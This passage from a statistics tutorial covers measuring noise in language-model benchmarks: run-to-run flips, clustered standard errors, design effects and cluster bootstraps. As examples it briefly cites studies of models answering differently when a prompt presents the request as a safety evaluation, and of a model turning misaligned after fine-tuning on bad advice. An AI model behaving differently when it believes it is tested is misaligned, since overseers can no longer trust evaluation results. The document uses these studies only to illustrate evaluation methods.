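Wang's finding depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, though total noise stayed about the same. Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired variance is roughly p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. In the running example, this gives a standard error of 6.8 points, close to the actual 6.3. For the Llama model with the quantized cache, which Kübler and colleagues tested at temperature 0, it gives 0.31 points instead of the measured 0.19. The rule probably overestimates the standard error for near copies of a model under greedy decoding.

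The variance of item averages over K runs includes 1/K of the prediction noise variance, so estimating the item variance from a few runs requires subtracting that share. When Wang left out this correction with five runs per item, the estimated paired data variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

More runs also make tiny differences statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of being right on every question and another has 61%, enough runs will always separate them, and the evaluator still has to decide whether one point matters. Wang points out that it may not matter if the final product asks the model each question many times and takes the most common answer, because on true/false questions both models would then approach 100% accuracy.

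### Flips when nothing has changed

Kübler and colleagues' reruns show how uneven prediction noise can be, even at temperature 0. They first served the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs, then repeated the test with the same setup, with one GPU, and with older A100 GPUs. The table gives the share of answers that flipped between right and wrong.

| Benchmark | Items | Same setup | One GPU | A100 GPUs |
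|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | 0% | 1.23% | 1.30% |
| GPQA (science) | 1,192 | 0% | 0.59% | 2.18% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 0.55% | 6.65% | 6.28% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 6.56% | 6.76% | 7.36% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 12,032 | 0% | 1.25% | 1.52% |
| MUSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 0% | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| All | 25,282 | 1.31% | 2.40% | 2.73% |

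With the same setup, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH. Rane also saw the most flips on mathematics problems with long solutions, where one altered token has many chances to affect the result. An average flip rate over several benchmarks is therefore a poor estimate of the noise on any one of them.

These rates also measure prediction noise directly. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the sum of the two runs' variances. If the copy with the quantized cache is as noisy as the original, prediction noise accounts for about 15% of the paired variance over all the benchmarks and 41% on MATH. Extra runs would therefore reduce the variance somewhat on MATH and hardly at all elsewhere.

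The second run of the unchanged model, which gives a baseline for flips, can also serve as a no-change control for damage. The analyst compares the two runs exactly as they would compare the original and changed models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test in its paired design. The true mean damage in the control is zero, so a large measured value suggests a fault in the procedure.

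The control should include every difference between the two tests except the change itself. On IFEval, the copy with the quantized cache flipped 46 answers. Rerunning the unchanged model on the same eight GPUs flipped three, while moving it to one GPU flipped 36. If the quantized copy had also been moved to one GPU, a control on eight would have made quantization look responsible for many flips that the hardware change alone could have caused.

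One pair of runs may not be enough to estimate the baseline flip rate. Rane restarted an unchanged model three times on 3,380 items, and the number of answers that flipped between two restarts ranged from 25 to 62. When Rane used the pair with the fewest flips as the baseline, an automatic check rejected the third run, although the model was the same. Rane recommends at least three runs, some with the requests in a different order, since reordering flipped 1.72% of answers and restarting flipped 1.38%. Even if a rerun of 40 items flips no answers, the true flip rate could be as high as 7%, so a larger set of similar items would give a better baseline.

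Removing the noise can be easier. Rane repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines whose rounding doesn't depend on which requests share a batch. All five runs of the unchanged model then matched word for word, and speed fell by about 4%. An 8-bit memory cache still flipped 3.91% of answers, and all of these flips came from the lower precision. This method works only for greedy decoding on a server that the tester controls.

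The changed model should have a control too, because it may be noisier than the original. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the server for their 27-billion-parameter model, and 4 of 2,400 decisions changed. For one 4-bit copy, between 4 and 22 decisions changed, depending on which two of three restarts they compared. Quantization changed 136 decisions, far more than restarts could explain.

### Changes that a single run misses

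Repeated runs can also show which items got better or worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each at temperature 0.7. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. To find items with real changes, Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's improvement exceeds measurement error. The index divides the change in an item's score by an estimate of that change's standard error, and a result beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable.

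Between the Qwen versions, 15.3% of items reliably improved and 12.7% deteriorated. Most of the rest were uninformative because both versions always got them right or both always got them wrong. Excluding those items, the shares were 46.9% and 39.0%. The 2.8-point gain was the net result of large movements in both directions. For the Llama pair, Cacioli reports that 11.0% of all items improved and 10.3% deteriorated, or 33.7% and 28.4% of the informative ones. These figures can't all be right, since the shares of all items imply 426 changed items and the shares of informative items imply 591.

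Cacioli also compared single greedy runs of the two Llama models. These runs showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 items with reliable changes. If an item's chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 60%, for example, the greedy answer will usually still be right. Of the 329 items that flipped in the greedy runs, 83 (25%) had no reliable change.

The index probably finds too many changes. Cacioli used one standard error for all items in a pair, and for Llama a shift of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. But if both versions have a 50% chance of getting an item right, chance alone produces a shift at least that large about half the time, so the 42% could include some false changes. Noise can't explain most of the Qwen result, where the median reliable change was nine answers in ten. If a model will run at temperature 0, though, users will get the greedy answer, so a hidden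 shift in probability matters less.

### Averaging runs within each item

Forty items with five runs each give 200 answers per model, but there are still only 40 items. To explain the danger of counting runs as extra items, Kübler and colleagues use an extreme case in which every run gives the same answers. In the running example, five identical runs would turn six losses and one gain into 30 losses and five gains. The p-value from McNemar's test would fall from 0.0625 to 0.00001, although the extra runs added no information.

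The correct method is to average each model's score on an item over its runs, subtract one average from the other, and analyse the 40 differences. If the original model is right on all five runs and the changed model on three, the difference is 0.4. Fractional differences require a permutation test or a t-test instead of McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues used a permutation test for a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, with 24 runs per item on AIME25 and GPQA. A rerun of the unchanged model scored 0.47 points higher than the original run, with a one-sided p-value for degradation of 0.76. Limiting the model's context to 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000 lowered the score by 7 points, with a p-value of 0.00001.

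Zhou and colleagues measured how the mistake affects intervals for single models. When they pooled five runs of 99 problems as if they were 495 problems, the interval was about half the correct width for new problems. It was about twice the correct width for the fixed set, because pooling counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise between runs.

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent each of 30 problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 five times with a request for high reasoning effort and five times without specifying the effort. High effort is the documented default, so the experiment is close to a no-change control. The model got 139 of 150 answers right with the request and 137 without it. Moon used the correct method, averaging the five calls for each item and then resampling whole items, keeping all their calls together.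 The accuracy difference was +0.0133, with a 95% interval of [−0.0267, +0.0467].

The interval includes zero, as it should if the settings are equivalent, but even with 300 answers it does not rule out a gain of more than 4 points. It is too narrow for any problem to have been right on all five calls under one setting and wrong on all five under the other, so the differences in accuracy must have come from the six problems on which at least one setting gave both right and wrong answers. Much of the uncertainty was prediction noise, so more calls per problem would have narrowed the interval.

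Calls with the explicit request cost about one cent more on average (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents), which casts some doubt on the idea that nothing had changed. The settings may differ in some undocumented way, or the order of the calls may have mattered, since Moon always put the explicit request first in the queue. Randomizing the order would have made the second explanation much less likely.

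## How related items widen the uncertainty

An analyst can average five answers to the same question and count them as one item. Five items from the same template carry more information than one item but less than five unrelated ones. The more strongly their results are correlated, the less information they carry. In the running example, the 40 items carry only about as much information as 15 unrelated ones, so the evidence that the change did any harm is much weaker.

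### Intraclass correlation and design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance in item results that lies between families:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

At ρ = 0, items in the same family are no more alike than items from different families. At ρ = 1, every item in a family has the same result. The same number is the correlation between two items drawn from one family. (It is not the correlation between two models' scores, for which earlier formulas used the same letter.)

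Take a family of m items, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

If the items were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish defined in 1965 as the actual variance divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. If the families are equally large and independent, the same factor applies to the mean of the whole test. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which makes the interval about 22% wider. Dividing the item count by the design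 effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated items that would give the same precision.

Even a low correlation matters when families are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a design effect of 3.4 for safety prompts in families of 25 with a ρ of 0.1, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

### The clustered standard error of a paired difference

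The analyst doesn't need to know ρ to get a standard error that allows for families. Miller gives a formula that works directly on the paired differences:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(d_{ic} - \bar d)(d_{jc} - \bar d)}$$

Here d_ic is the damage to item i in family c, d̄ is the mean damage over all n items, and i and j both run over the items of family c. When i and j are the same item, the product is a squared deviation from the mean, and these terms alone would give the ordinary standard error. When they are different items, the product is positive if both were damaged more than average or both less. The formula leaves out products of items from different families because it assumes that families are independent.

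An easier way to do the same calculation is to add up the deviations within each family, square each family's total, and sum the squares. In the running example, the five items in family F have 7.0 nats of damage in total, while five average items would have 1.175, so the family's total deviation is 5.825 and its square is 33.9. The squares for the other seven families add up to only 6.6. The clustered standard error is therefore √40.5/40, or 0.159 nats, compared with 0.098 if all 40 items are treated as unrelated.

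| | Ignoring families | Allowing for families |
|---|---|---|
| Mean damage (nats) | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Standard error | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) | 0.04 to 0.43 | −0.08 to 0.55 |

The item-level interval excludes zero only because it ignores families. With just eight families, even the wider interval is probably too narrow.

The clustered formula divides by n, while the ordinary one divides by n − 1. Dividing by n in both gives an item-level standard error of 0.0965 and a design effect of (0.159/0.0965)², or about 2.7. Setting 1 + 4ρ equal to 2.7 gives a ρ of about 0.43. The effective sample size is 40/2.7, or about 15.

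That value of ρ depends heavily on family F. Without it, the same calculation on the remaining 35 items gives 0.03. Another sample of eight families might easily have contained no family like F, and the analyst would then have concluded that grouping hardly mattered.

The right/wrong scores give a similar result. Because most of the lost answers are in F, the standard error of the 12.5-point drop rises from 6.3 to 10.0 points. The formula that ignores pairing gives 10.3 points, so in this data set accounting for families removes almost all the precision gained from pairing. The interval runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 7.

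How a test divides its items among families can matter more than how many items it has. The table gives the effective sample size of 40 items at two values of ρ.

| Arrangement | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 unrelated items | 40 | 40 |
| 20 families of 2 | 38 | 28 |
| 8 families of 5 | 33 | 15 |
| 4 families of 10 | 28 | 8 |
| 2 families of 20 | 21 | 4 |

Writing more variants of the same templates soon stops helping. As each family grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of families divided by ρ, which is about 19 in the example. Doubling each of the eight families to ten items would raise the effective sample size from 15 to 16, while adding eight new families of five items would raise it to 29.

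### Why the scores' own correlation can mislead

The ρ in these formulas must be the correlation of the differences, which can cluster quite differently from the scores. If a reading passage is obscure, both models will do badly on all its questions, so each model's scores will be correlated within passages. But subtracting one score from the other removes the passage's difficulty, just as it removes the difficulty of a single item, and leaves the variation in how much the change harmed each family. If the change does equal harm everywhere, the damage does not cluster, however strongly the scores do. Conversely, family F would dominate the variance of the damage even if the original model had scored no worse on F than on the other families.

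Most published figures are for single-model scores rather than paired differences. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which poses 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. It was only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. Multiplying the paired standard error by three would probably overstate the uncertainty when comparing two models on DROP, because some of the clustering cancels when one model's scores are subtracted from the other's.

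*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models that cite sources name individual people, treats comparisons between groups of prompts separately from comparisons between models. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each. For comparisons between groups of prompts, ρ was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent responses. For comparisons between models, the same correction would adjust the uncertainty in the wrong direction, because every model answered every prompt. Some correction may still be necessary if one model's advantage varies from prompt to prompt, but the analyst has to calculate it from the differences between the models.

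In one industrial benchmark, accounting for related items appears to have widened the uncertainty less for a paired difference than for single-model scores. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules for diagnosing faults in building equipment, or about 44 questions per rule. Treating the rule as the unit of analysis made confidence intervals for single models 3.2 times as wide. In a paired test of the top two models, the t-statistic fell from 1.43 to 0.66, and neither analysis could separate the two models. If the estimated gap was about the same in both analyses, the standard error of the difference grew by a factor of only 2.2.

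De Silva and colleagues also report a ρ of 0.896 for single models' scores, which would shrink the 5,180 questions to an effective sample of about 130. But a ρ that high would make intervals more than six times as wide, and they measured a factor of only 3.2, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.22 and an effective sample of nearly 500. The spread of accuracy across rules implies a similar ρ, because its standard deviation averaged 0.222, which when squared is about a quarter of the total variance for a model with 75% accuracy. The measured widths are therefore a better guide than the reported correlation.

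### One hundred problems from ten templates

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, the statistician Guang Qiu measured how much a model's score varies between tests of the same size when the problems come from fewer sources. A small mathematics model had answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates from GSM-Symbolic. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from this pool, keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same.

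| Templates | Variants of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 |

The ordinary confidence interval missed the extra spread caused by related items. Variants of the same template were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation (ρ) of about 0.74. At that value, going from five to ten variants per template reduces the standard deviation by only 2%.

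Qiu tested whether an evaluator could predict the loss of precision in advance. With ρ estimated from 15 separate source questions, the textbook formula predicts that the standard deviation for ten templates of ten variants should be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8 times that for 100 templates. The measured ratio on the remaining questions was 3.5.

The discrepancy comes from the limited supply of templates. The formula assumes an unlimited number, but the 100-template tests used 30 of the 40 hardest templates available. Two such tests share most of their templates, so their scores vary less than the formula predicts. The standard *finite-population correction* multiplies the between-template variance by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of templates drawn and T is the number in the pool. For 30 out of 40, the factor is 0.25. With this correction, the predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio was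 3.52.

Whether to apply the correction depends on the estimand. The correction is right for predicting a model's score on a fixed pool of templates from a sample of them. For templates that nobody has written yet, there is no fixed pool, and Qiu recommends widening the ordinary interval by the uncorrected factor of 2.8. The running example also has no correction, because it treats its eight families as a sample from an unlimited population. If the developer's product only ever used ten templates and the test covered eight of them, the correction would shrink the between-family variance by a factor of five.

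Results on tasks from the same SWE-bench Verified repository are much less correlated than results on questions from the same GSM-Symbolic template. The benchmark takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu analysed the public results of 129 coding agents on them. The median ρ was 0.034. It fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, so much of the repository effect came from some repositories having harder tasks. For a test of 40 tasks, the standard deviation rose from 7.1 points with random tasks to 9.0 with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, which makes the two-repository test about as precise as a test of 26 random tasks.

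Scores on five tasks from each of eight repositories varied slightly less than scores on 40 random tasks. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so every such test included eight of those ten, and the mix of repositories hardly changed. Without the finite-population correction, Qiu's predictions for SWE-bench were 25–35% too high.

These results are all for single models' scores. Qiu warns that in automated development pipelines, a ten-point difference between two candidates can be noise on 100 problems from ten templates. This is true if each candidate gets its own draw of templates. If both answer the same 100 problems, the difficulty of the templates cancels, leaving only differences in how the candidates handle each template. A ρ measured on one model also may not hold for another. Among the SWE-bench agents, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 even without the most extreme 10%.

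### Clustering in differences between models

Kotawala measured ρ for the differences themselves, using the answers of ten leading open models to the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as families of about 859 questions each. For the nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks, the median ρ was 0.001. In families of that size, even a ρ this small gives a design effect of 1.88, so the questions provide only as much information as little more than half as many independent ones.

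A few pairs had much larger design effects. Kotawala highlights two, at 31.5 and 6.7, and a third pair had a design effect of 11.5. The pair at 31.5 had a ρ of only 0.036. One of its models was 6.6 points more accurate overall, and the gap was concentrated in particular subjects. If the analyst ignores subjects, about 430 questions are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Accounting for subjects raises the number to about 13,600, more than the benchmark contains.

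The design effects closely follow how similar the two models are:

| Correlation between the models' scores | Design effects |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or higher (four pairs) | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 |
| 0.75 (one pair) | 1.9 |
| Below 0.60 (four pairs) | 3.5, 6.7, 11.5, 31.5 |

This is encouraging for testing compressed copies such as the Llama model with the quantized cache, whose scores correlated strongly with the original's. But nine pairs is a small sample, and a high overall correlation doesn't rule out concentrated damage. For example, a fine-tune could leave performance unchanged in 13 subjects and severely reduce it in the fourteenth.

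### What counts as a family

Whether the comparison with a design effect of 31.5 needs 13,600 questions depends on how the test's subjects were chosen. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a result by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues that the need to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the units or assigned the treatment, and that correlation within groups is not enough to establish it.

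Which items count as a family depends on what would change if someone built the test again. If the new version would have new templates, the choice of templates adds chance variation, and each template is a family. If it would have the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, differences between subjects don't make the result vary. Kotawala's clustered figures are therefore too pessimistic for someone who wants to know which model is better at MMLU-Pro's mix of subjects, but they suit someone who wants to generalize to other subjects. Kotawala presents the analysis as a sensitivity check and tries several other groupings.

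The choice of grouping can greatly affect the result. In one of those groupings, Kotawala divided the questions into four bands according to how many of the ten models got them right. The median ρ rose to 0.019, and the benchmark became too small to resolve any of the nine pairs at their observed gaps. Four pairs were unresolved without clustering, and six were unresolved when the questions were grouped by subject. Random groups gave a ρ of about zero, as they should. But the difficulty bands are not sampled from any larger population. Models can hardly differ on questions that nearly all of them get right, so grouping by difficulty is bound to create some correlation. An evaluator who wants a particular mix of easy and hard items should fix that mix when choosing them.

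Qiu shows that the same mistake is possible with MATH-500, which has no record of shared sources. Its problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. Qiu treated these as families and drew tests that each contained all the problems from 12 of them. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.14 times as large, close to the measured ratio of 2.87. But when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every test, ordinary intervals worked well again, so the extra variation had come entirely from changes in the mix. The design effect formula will fit whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, so a good fit doesn't show that the groups are families.

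Items are usually best grouped into families by the source they share, such as a passage, a template or a scenario. If sources are nested, the right choice is the outermost one that would change in a new version of the test. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from 100 original questions, each with templates at two or three difficulty levels. When Qiu first split the data by template, 28 to 37 of the original questions ended up on both sides. This didn't change the estimate of ρ for ordinary accuracy, but it might in another evaluation. If templates A and B in the running example were both adapted from one older question, they would belong in the same family.

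For benchmarks without source labels, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes inferring the families from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning. The method groups prompts with similar embeddings and uses the number of groups as the effective sample size. This assumes that all prompts in a group have the same chance of success, and it counts each group as one observation regardless of size, the extreme case of ρ = 1. Similar wording is also an imperfect sign of a shared source, since two questions about the same passage can be worded quite differently. Inferred families are a reasonable fallback, but recording each item's source when writing it is easier and more reliable.

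Sometimes items overlap so much that they can't be divided into separate families. In *Compression Does Not End at Selection*, Hong and Zhang (2026) studied how models use a compressed cache of earlier text. They changed the positions assigned to the stored text and compared answers before and after. One of their tests, LongMemEval-S, has 500 questions about long chat histories, and many of the histories reuse the same chat sessions. A question can share one session with a second question and a different session with a third. When Hong and Zhang linked all such questions, the whole test became a single family, so they could not calculate a useful interval.

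Hong and Zhang instead treated each question record as its own family. For one model and compression method, this gave a gain of 11.8 points, with an interval from 8.0 to 15.8. They state that the interval depends on treating the records as separately sampled. When all 500 questions are linked into a single family, the correlation between them can't be estimated from the data. The questions may still provide more information than a single question would, since sharing one session out of many may create little correlation. Hong and Zhang's other two tests had natural families, whole conversations in one and simulated users in the other.

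## Resampling whole families of items

The clustered standard error gives a symmetric interval, −0.08 to 0.55 nats in the running example. But the uncertainty is lopsided, because family F accounted for about three-quarters of the damage. Another eight families could have come out much worse than these, but not much better. For statistics other than a mean, such as a median or a fitted curve, a standard error formula may also be hard to derive. The *bootstrap*, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, helps with both problems. The analyst draws thousands of artificial samples from the real data and measures how much the estimate varies among them. In a *cluster bootstrap*, the analyst builds each sample by drawing whole families.

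### The algorithm

For a test with G families:

1. Draw G families at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every item, every run and both models' scores for each drawn family.
3. Label repeated draws of a family as separate families.
4. Recompute the paired estimate, such as mean damage, exactly as for the real data.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 10,000 times.
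6. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Resampling whole families preserves the correlation within them. With eight families of five items each, each draw misses family F with probability 7/8, so a resample of eight families has no items from F with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34%. If the analyst redrew 40 single items instead, only 0.5% of resamples would have no items from F, and the interval would barely reflect how the result could differ if the test had not included that family.

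Resampling whole families also preserves the balance of a designed test, whereas resampling single cases would change the mix at random. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models protect users from housing scams. Each of its 20 scenario families has 15 cases, which combine five kinds of conversation (one legitimate and four fraudulent) with three styles of wording. Any resample of 20 families therefore has 60 legitimate cases and 240 scams, as in the original test.

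Each resample must use the same families for both models, because difficulty cancels only when they answer the same items. With separate draws, the original model's resample might have three copies of an easy family that the changed model's resample lacks, and the resulting gap would look like damage from the change. Separate draws are right only when the scores are not paired. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, studied how often models report errors in correct mathematical solutions. Every condition used the same solutions, so they bootstrapped the per-item differences. Some of their other measures combined this false-alarm rate with the detection rate on a different set of flawed solutions, and for those measures they resampled the two sets independently.

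The labels in step 3 don't affect a plain mean, but they do affect calculations that use family membership. If F appears twice and the analyst merges the copies into one family of ten items, a clustered standard error for that resample will be too large.

The number of repetitions affects only the simulation noise. With 10,000 repetitions, 250 results lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, but with 1,000 only 25 do, and the ends shift noticeably if the analyst reruns the simulation with new random numbers. More repetitions add no information about the families, and eight families can form only 6,435 different resamples.

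### What eight families can show

In the running example, the resampled means have a standard deviation of 0.159 nats, the same as the clustered standard error. Their distribution is far from normal, though, because each mean depends mostly on how many copies of F the resample has.

| Copies of F | Share of resamples | Average of the resampled means (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.24 |
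| 2 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.60 |

The percentile interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.58 nats, which excludes zero but doesn't prove that the change did harm. None of the eight families has a negative mean (the lowest, C and E, are at exactly zero), so no resample can average below zero. If one family in ten in the wider population improved after the change, a sample of eight would include none of them 43% of the time.

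The right/wrong scores show how much this depends on luck. Family B gained one right answer, which is enough for some resamples to show an improvement. The percentile interval for the change in accuracy includes zero, running from a loss of 35 points to a gain of 2.5.

### BCa and bootstrap-t intervals

The percentile interval is the simplest of several that an analyst can compute from the same resamples. The *BCa* interval (for "bias-corrected and accelerated") replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with others, which it finds from

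$$\alpha' = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z}{1 - a(z_0 + z)}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. The bias correction z₀ is the normal score for the share of resampled estimates that fall below the real one, and it is zero if that share is 50%. The acceleration a corrects for skewness. To calculate it, the analyst leaves out each family g in turn, which gives G estimates θ₍₋g₎ with average θ̄:

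$$a = \frac{\sum_g (\bar\theta - \theta_{(-g)})^3}{6\left[\sum_g (\bar\theta - \theta_{(-g)})^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

In the running example, about 55% of the resampled means are below 0.235, which gives a z₀ of 0.13. With a equal to 0.12, the BCa interval runs from roughly the 9th to the 99.8th percentile of the resampled means.

The *bootstrap-t*, or studentized, interval requires a standard error from every resample. The analyst subtracts the original estimate from each resampled one, divides by that resample's standard error, and uses the percentiles of these ratios in place of ±1.96. This interval can be more accurate than the percentile interval if the standard errors are stable, but in the running example they aren't. A resample without F, G or D has a tiny standard error, so its ratio is enormous, and the 2.5th percentile of the ratios is about −20.

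| Method | 95% interval for mean damage (nats) |
|---|---|
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | −0.08 to 0.55 |
| Percentile | 0.02 to 0.58 |
| BCa | 0.04 to 0.8 |
| Bootstrap-t | −0.01 to 3.5 |

The last interval extends beyond 3 nats, the damage to the worst single item. When methods disagree this much, the test probably has too few families for any of them. Percentile intervals from so few families tend to miss the true value too often. With dozens of families, the percentile interval is a reasonable default for a mean. BCa is better for a skewed estimate if there are enough families to measure the skewness. Bootstrap-t is mostly useful for means and regression coefficients with reliable standard errors.

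Rare events can make the bootstrap-t fail even with more families. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently when a prompt presents the request as part of a safety evaluation. One comparison was between the base and instruction-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. Each model answered each of 20 items 42 times. In each of 1,000 resamples, they drew 20 items with replacement, kept all 84 answers to each, gave repeated items new labels and refitted a logistic regression.

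The bootstrap-t agreed fairly well with the standard formula for refusals (p = 0.062 against 0.050), but for harmful answers the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18. The instruction-trained model gave only 48 harmful answers out of 840, and 29 of them were to a single item, which is absent from 36% of resamples of 20. In some resamples, harmful answers almost disappeared and the standard errors became unstable. The regression failed in 26 resamples, which Burnat and Davidson dropped.

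They kept 0.025 as the main result, partly because the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of resamples. A two-sided percentile test based on that share would give a p-value of about 0.01. The same data therefore give p-values of 0.01, 0.025 or 0.18, depending on the method, and choosing 0.025 is hard to justify. The standard formula needs many items, and Burnat and Davidson describe 20 as borderline. The failed resamples were also not a random subset, because the regression fails when there are too few harmful answers to fit. Twenty items probably can't settle the question. If the models had given no harmful answers at all, the bootstrap would have been useless, because every resample would also have had none.

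### Families of different sizes

The running example has five items in every family, so averaging over items and averaging over families give the same result. If the developer had written 20 items for F instead of five, with the same mean damage of 1.40 nats, the mean over all 55 items would be 0.55 nats, but the mean of the eight family means would still be 0.235.

The *item-weighted mean* estimates the damage to a randomly chosen item. It is the right choice if a family's size reflects how often users send such requests. The *family-weighted mean* estimates the average damage across families, counting each one equally. It is better when family sizes are arbitrary, perhaps because some templates were easier to vary than others. The analyst should choose between them before seeing the results and use the same weighting in every resample. The number of items varies between resamples, so to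 compute the item-weighted mean, the analyst has to divide by the number in that resample, not the original total.

Unequal numbers of answers can have the same effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad advice and then asked it 83 unrelated questions. A judge model rated 27.7% of the 2,100 answers misaligned. Eight of the questions supplied 1,200 of the 2,100 answers, so they counted for 57% of the result. They would have counted for 10% if every question had been weighted equally.

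METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compromises between weighting tasks equally and weighting families equally when it estimates *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks come in about 80 families of between one and 20 tasks. METR (2026) weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 counts about 4.5 times as much as a single task, instead of 20 times as much or the same amount. In the example with 20 items in F, this weighting would give a mean of 0.36 nats. METR recalculates the weights for every resample.

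### Redrawing families, items and runs

An analyst can also redraw items within families, or runs within items. As with the choice of families, the rule is to redraw whatever would change if someone repeated the test.

| If the repeated test had | Redraw | Standard error in the running example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The same items | Runs of each item, separately for each model | Unknown with one run |
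| New items from the same eight families | Items within each family | 0.065 |
| New families | Whole families | 0.159 |

The analyst redraws the two models' runs separately because their prediction noise is independent. To generalize to new families, the analyst only needs to redraw the families, because their means already vary with the items and runs they contain. Also redrawing the items inside each drawn family would count some of that variation twice, raising the standard error in the running example from 0.159 to 0.172 nats.

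METR uses a multi-level bootstrap of this kind. For each model, it redraws families, then tasks within them, then the model's attempts at each task, and refits the curve that relates success to task length. Version 1.1 of the suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, and each model typically makes six to eight attempts at each. The estimated horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) on this version, compared with 289 minutes (interval 110 to 1,268) on the previous one, which had 170 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, so the estimate for a strong model depends less on which long tasks a resample includes.

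METR resamples each model separately, so its intervals are for single models and not for the difference between two sets of results on the same tasks. This mattered when METR (2026) moved its tests to new software and reran five models on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old software (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 on the new (2.8 to 12.4). The intervals overlap heavily, but in paired t-tests on the task scores, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 both did significantly better on the old software. METR points out that the bootstrap intervals include the variation from drawing new tasks, so they overstate the variation between runs. The t-test's weakness is that it treats tasks from the same family as independent. A cluster bootstrap of the task-by-task differences would avoid both problems.

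A bootstrap interval also leaves out any uncertainty that the analyst doesn't resample. METR treats the human completion time for each task as known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for time horizons by 14%.

Resampling also cannot make up for tasks that the suite lacks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that version 1.1 gives unreliable estimates above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That round includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable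 Tasks* (2026).

### How much wider the intervals become

Published increases range from almost nothing to far more than the 65% in the running example.

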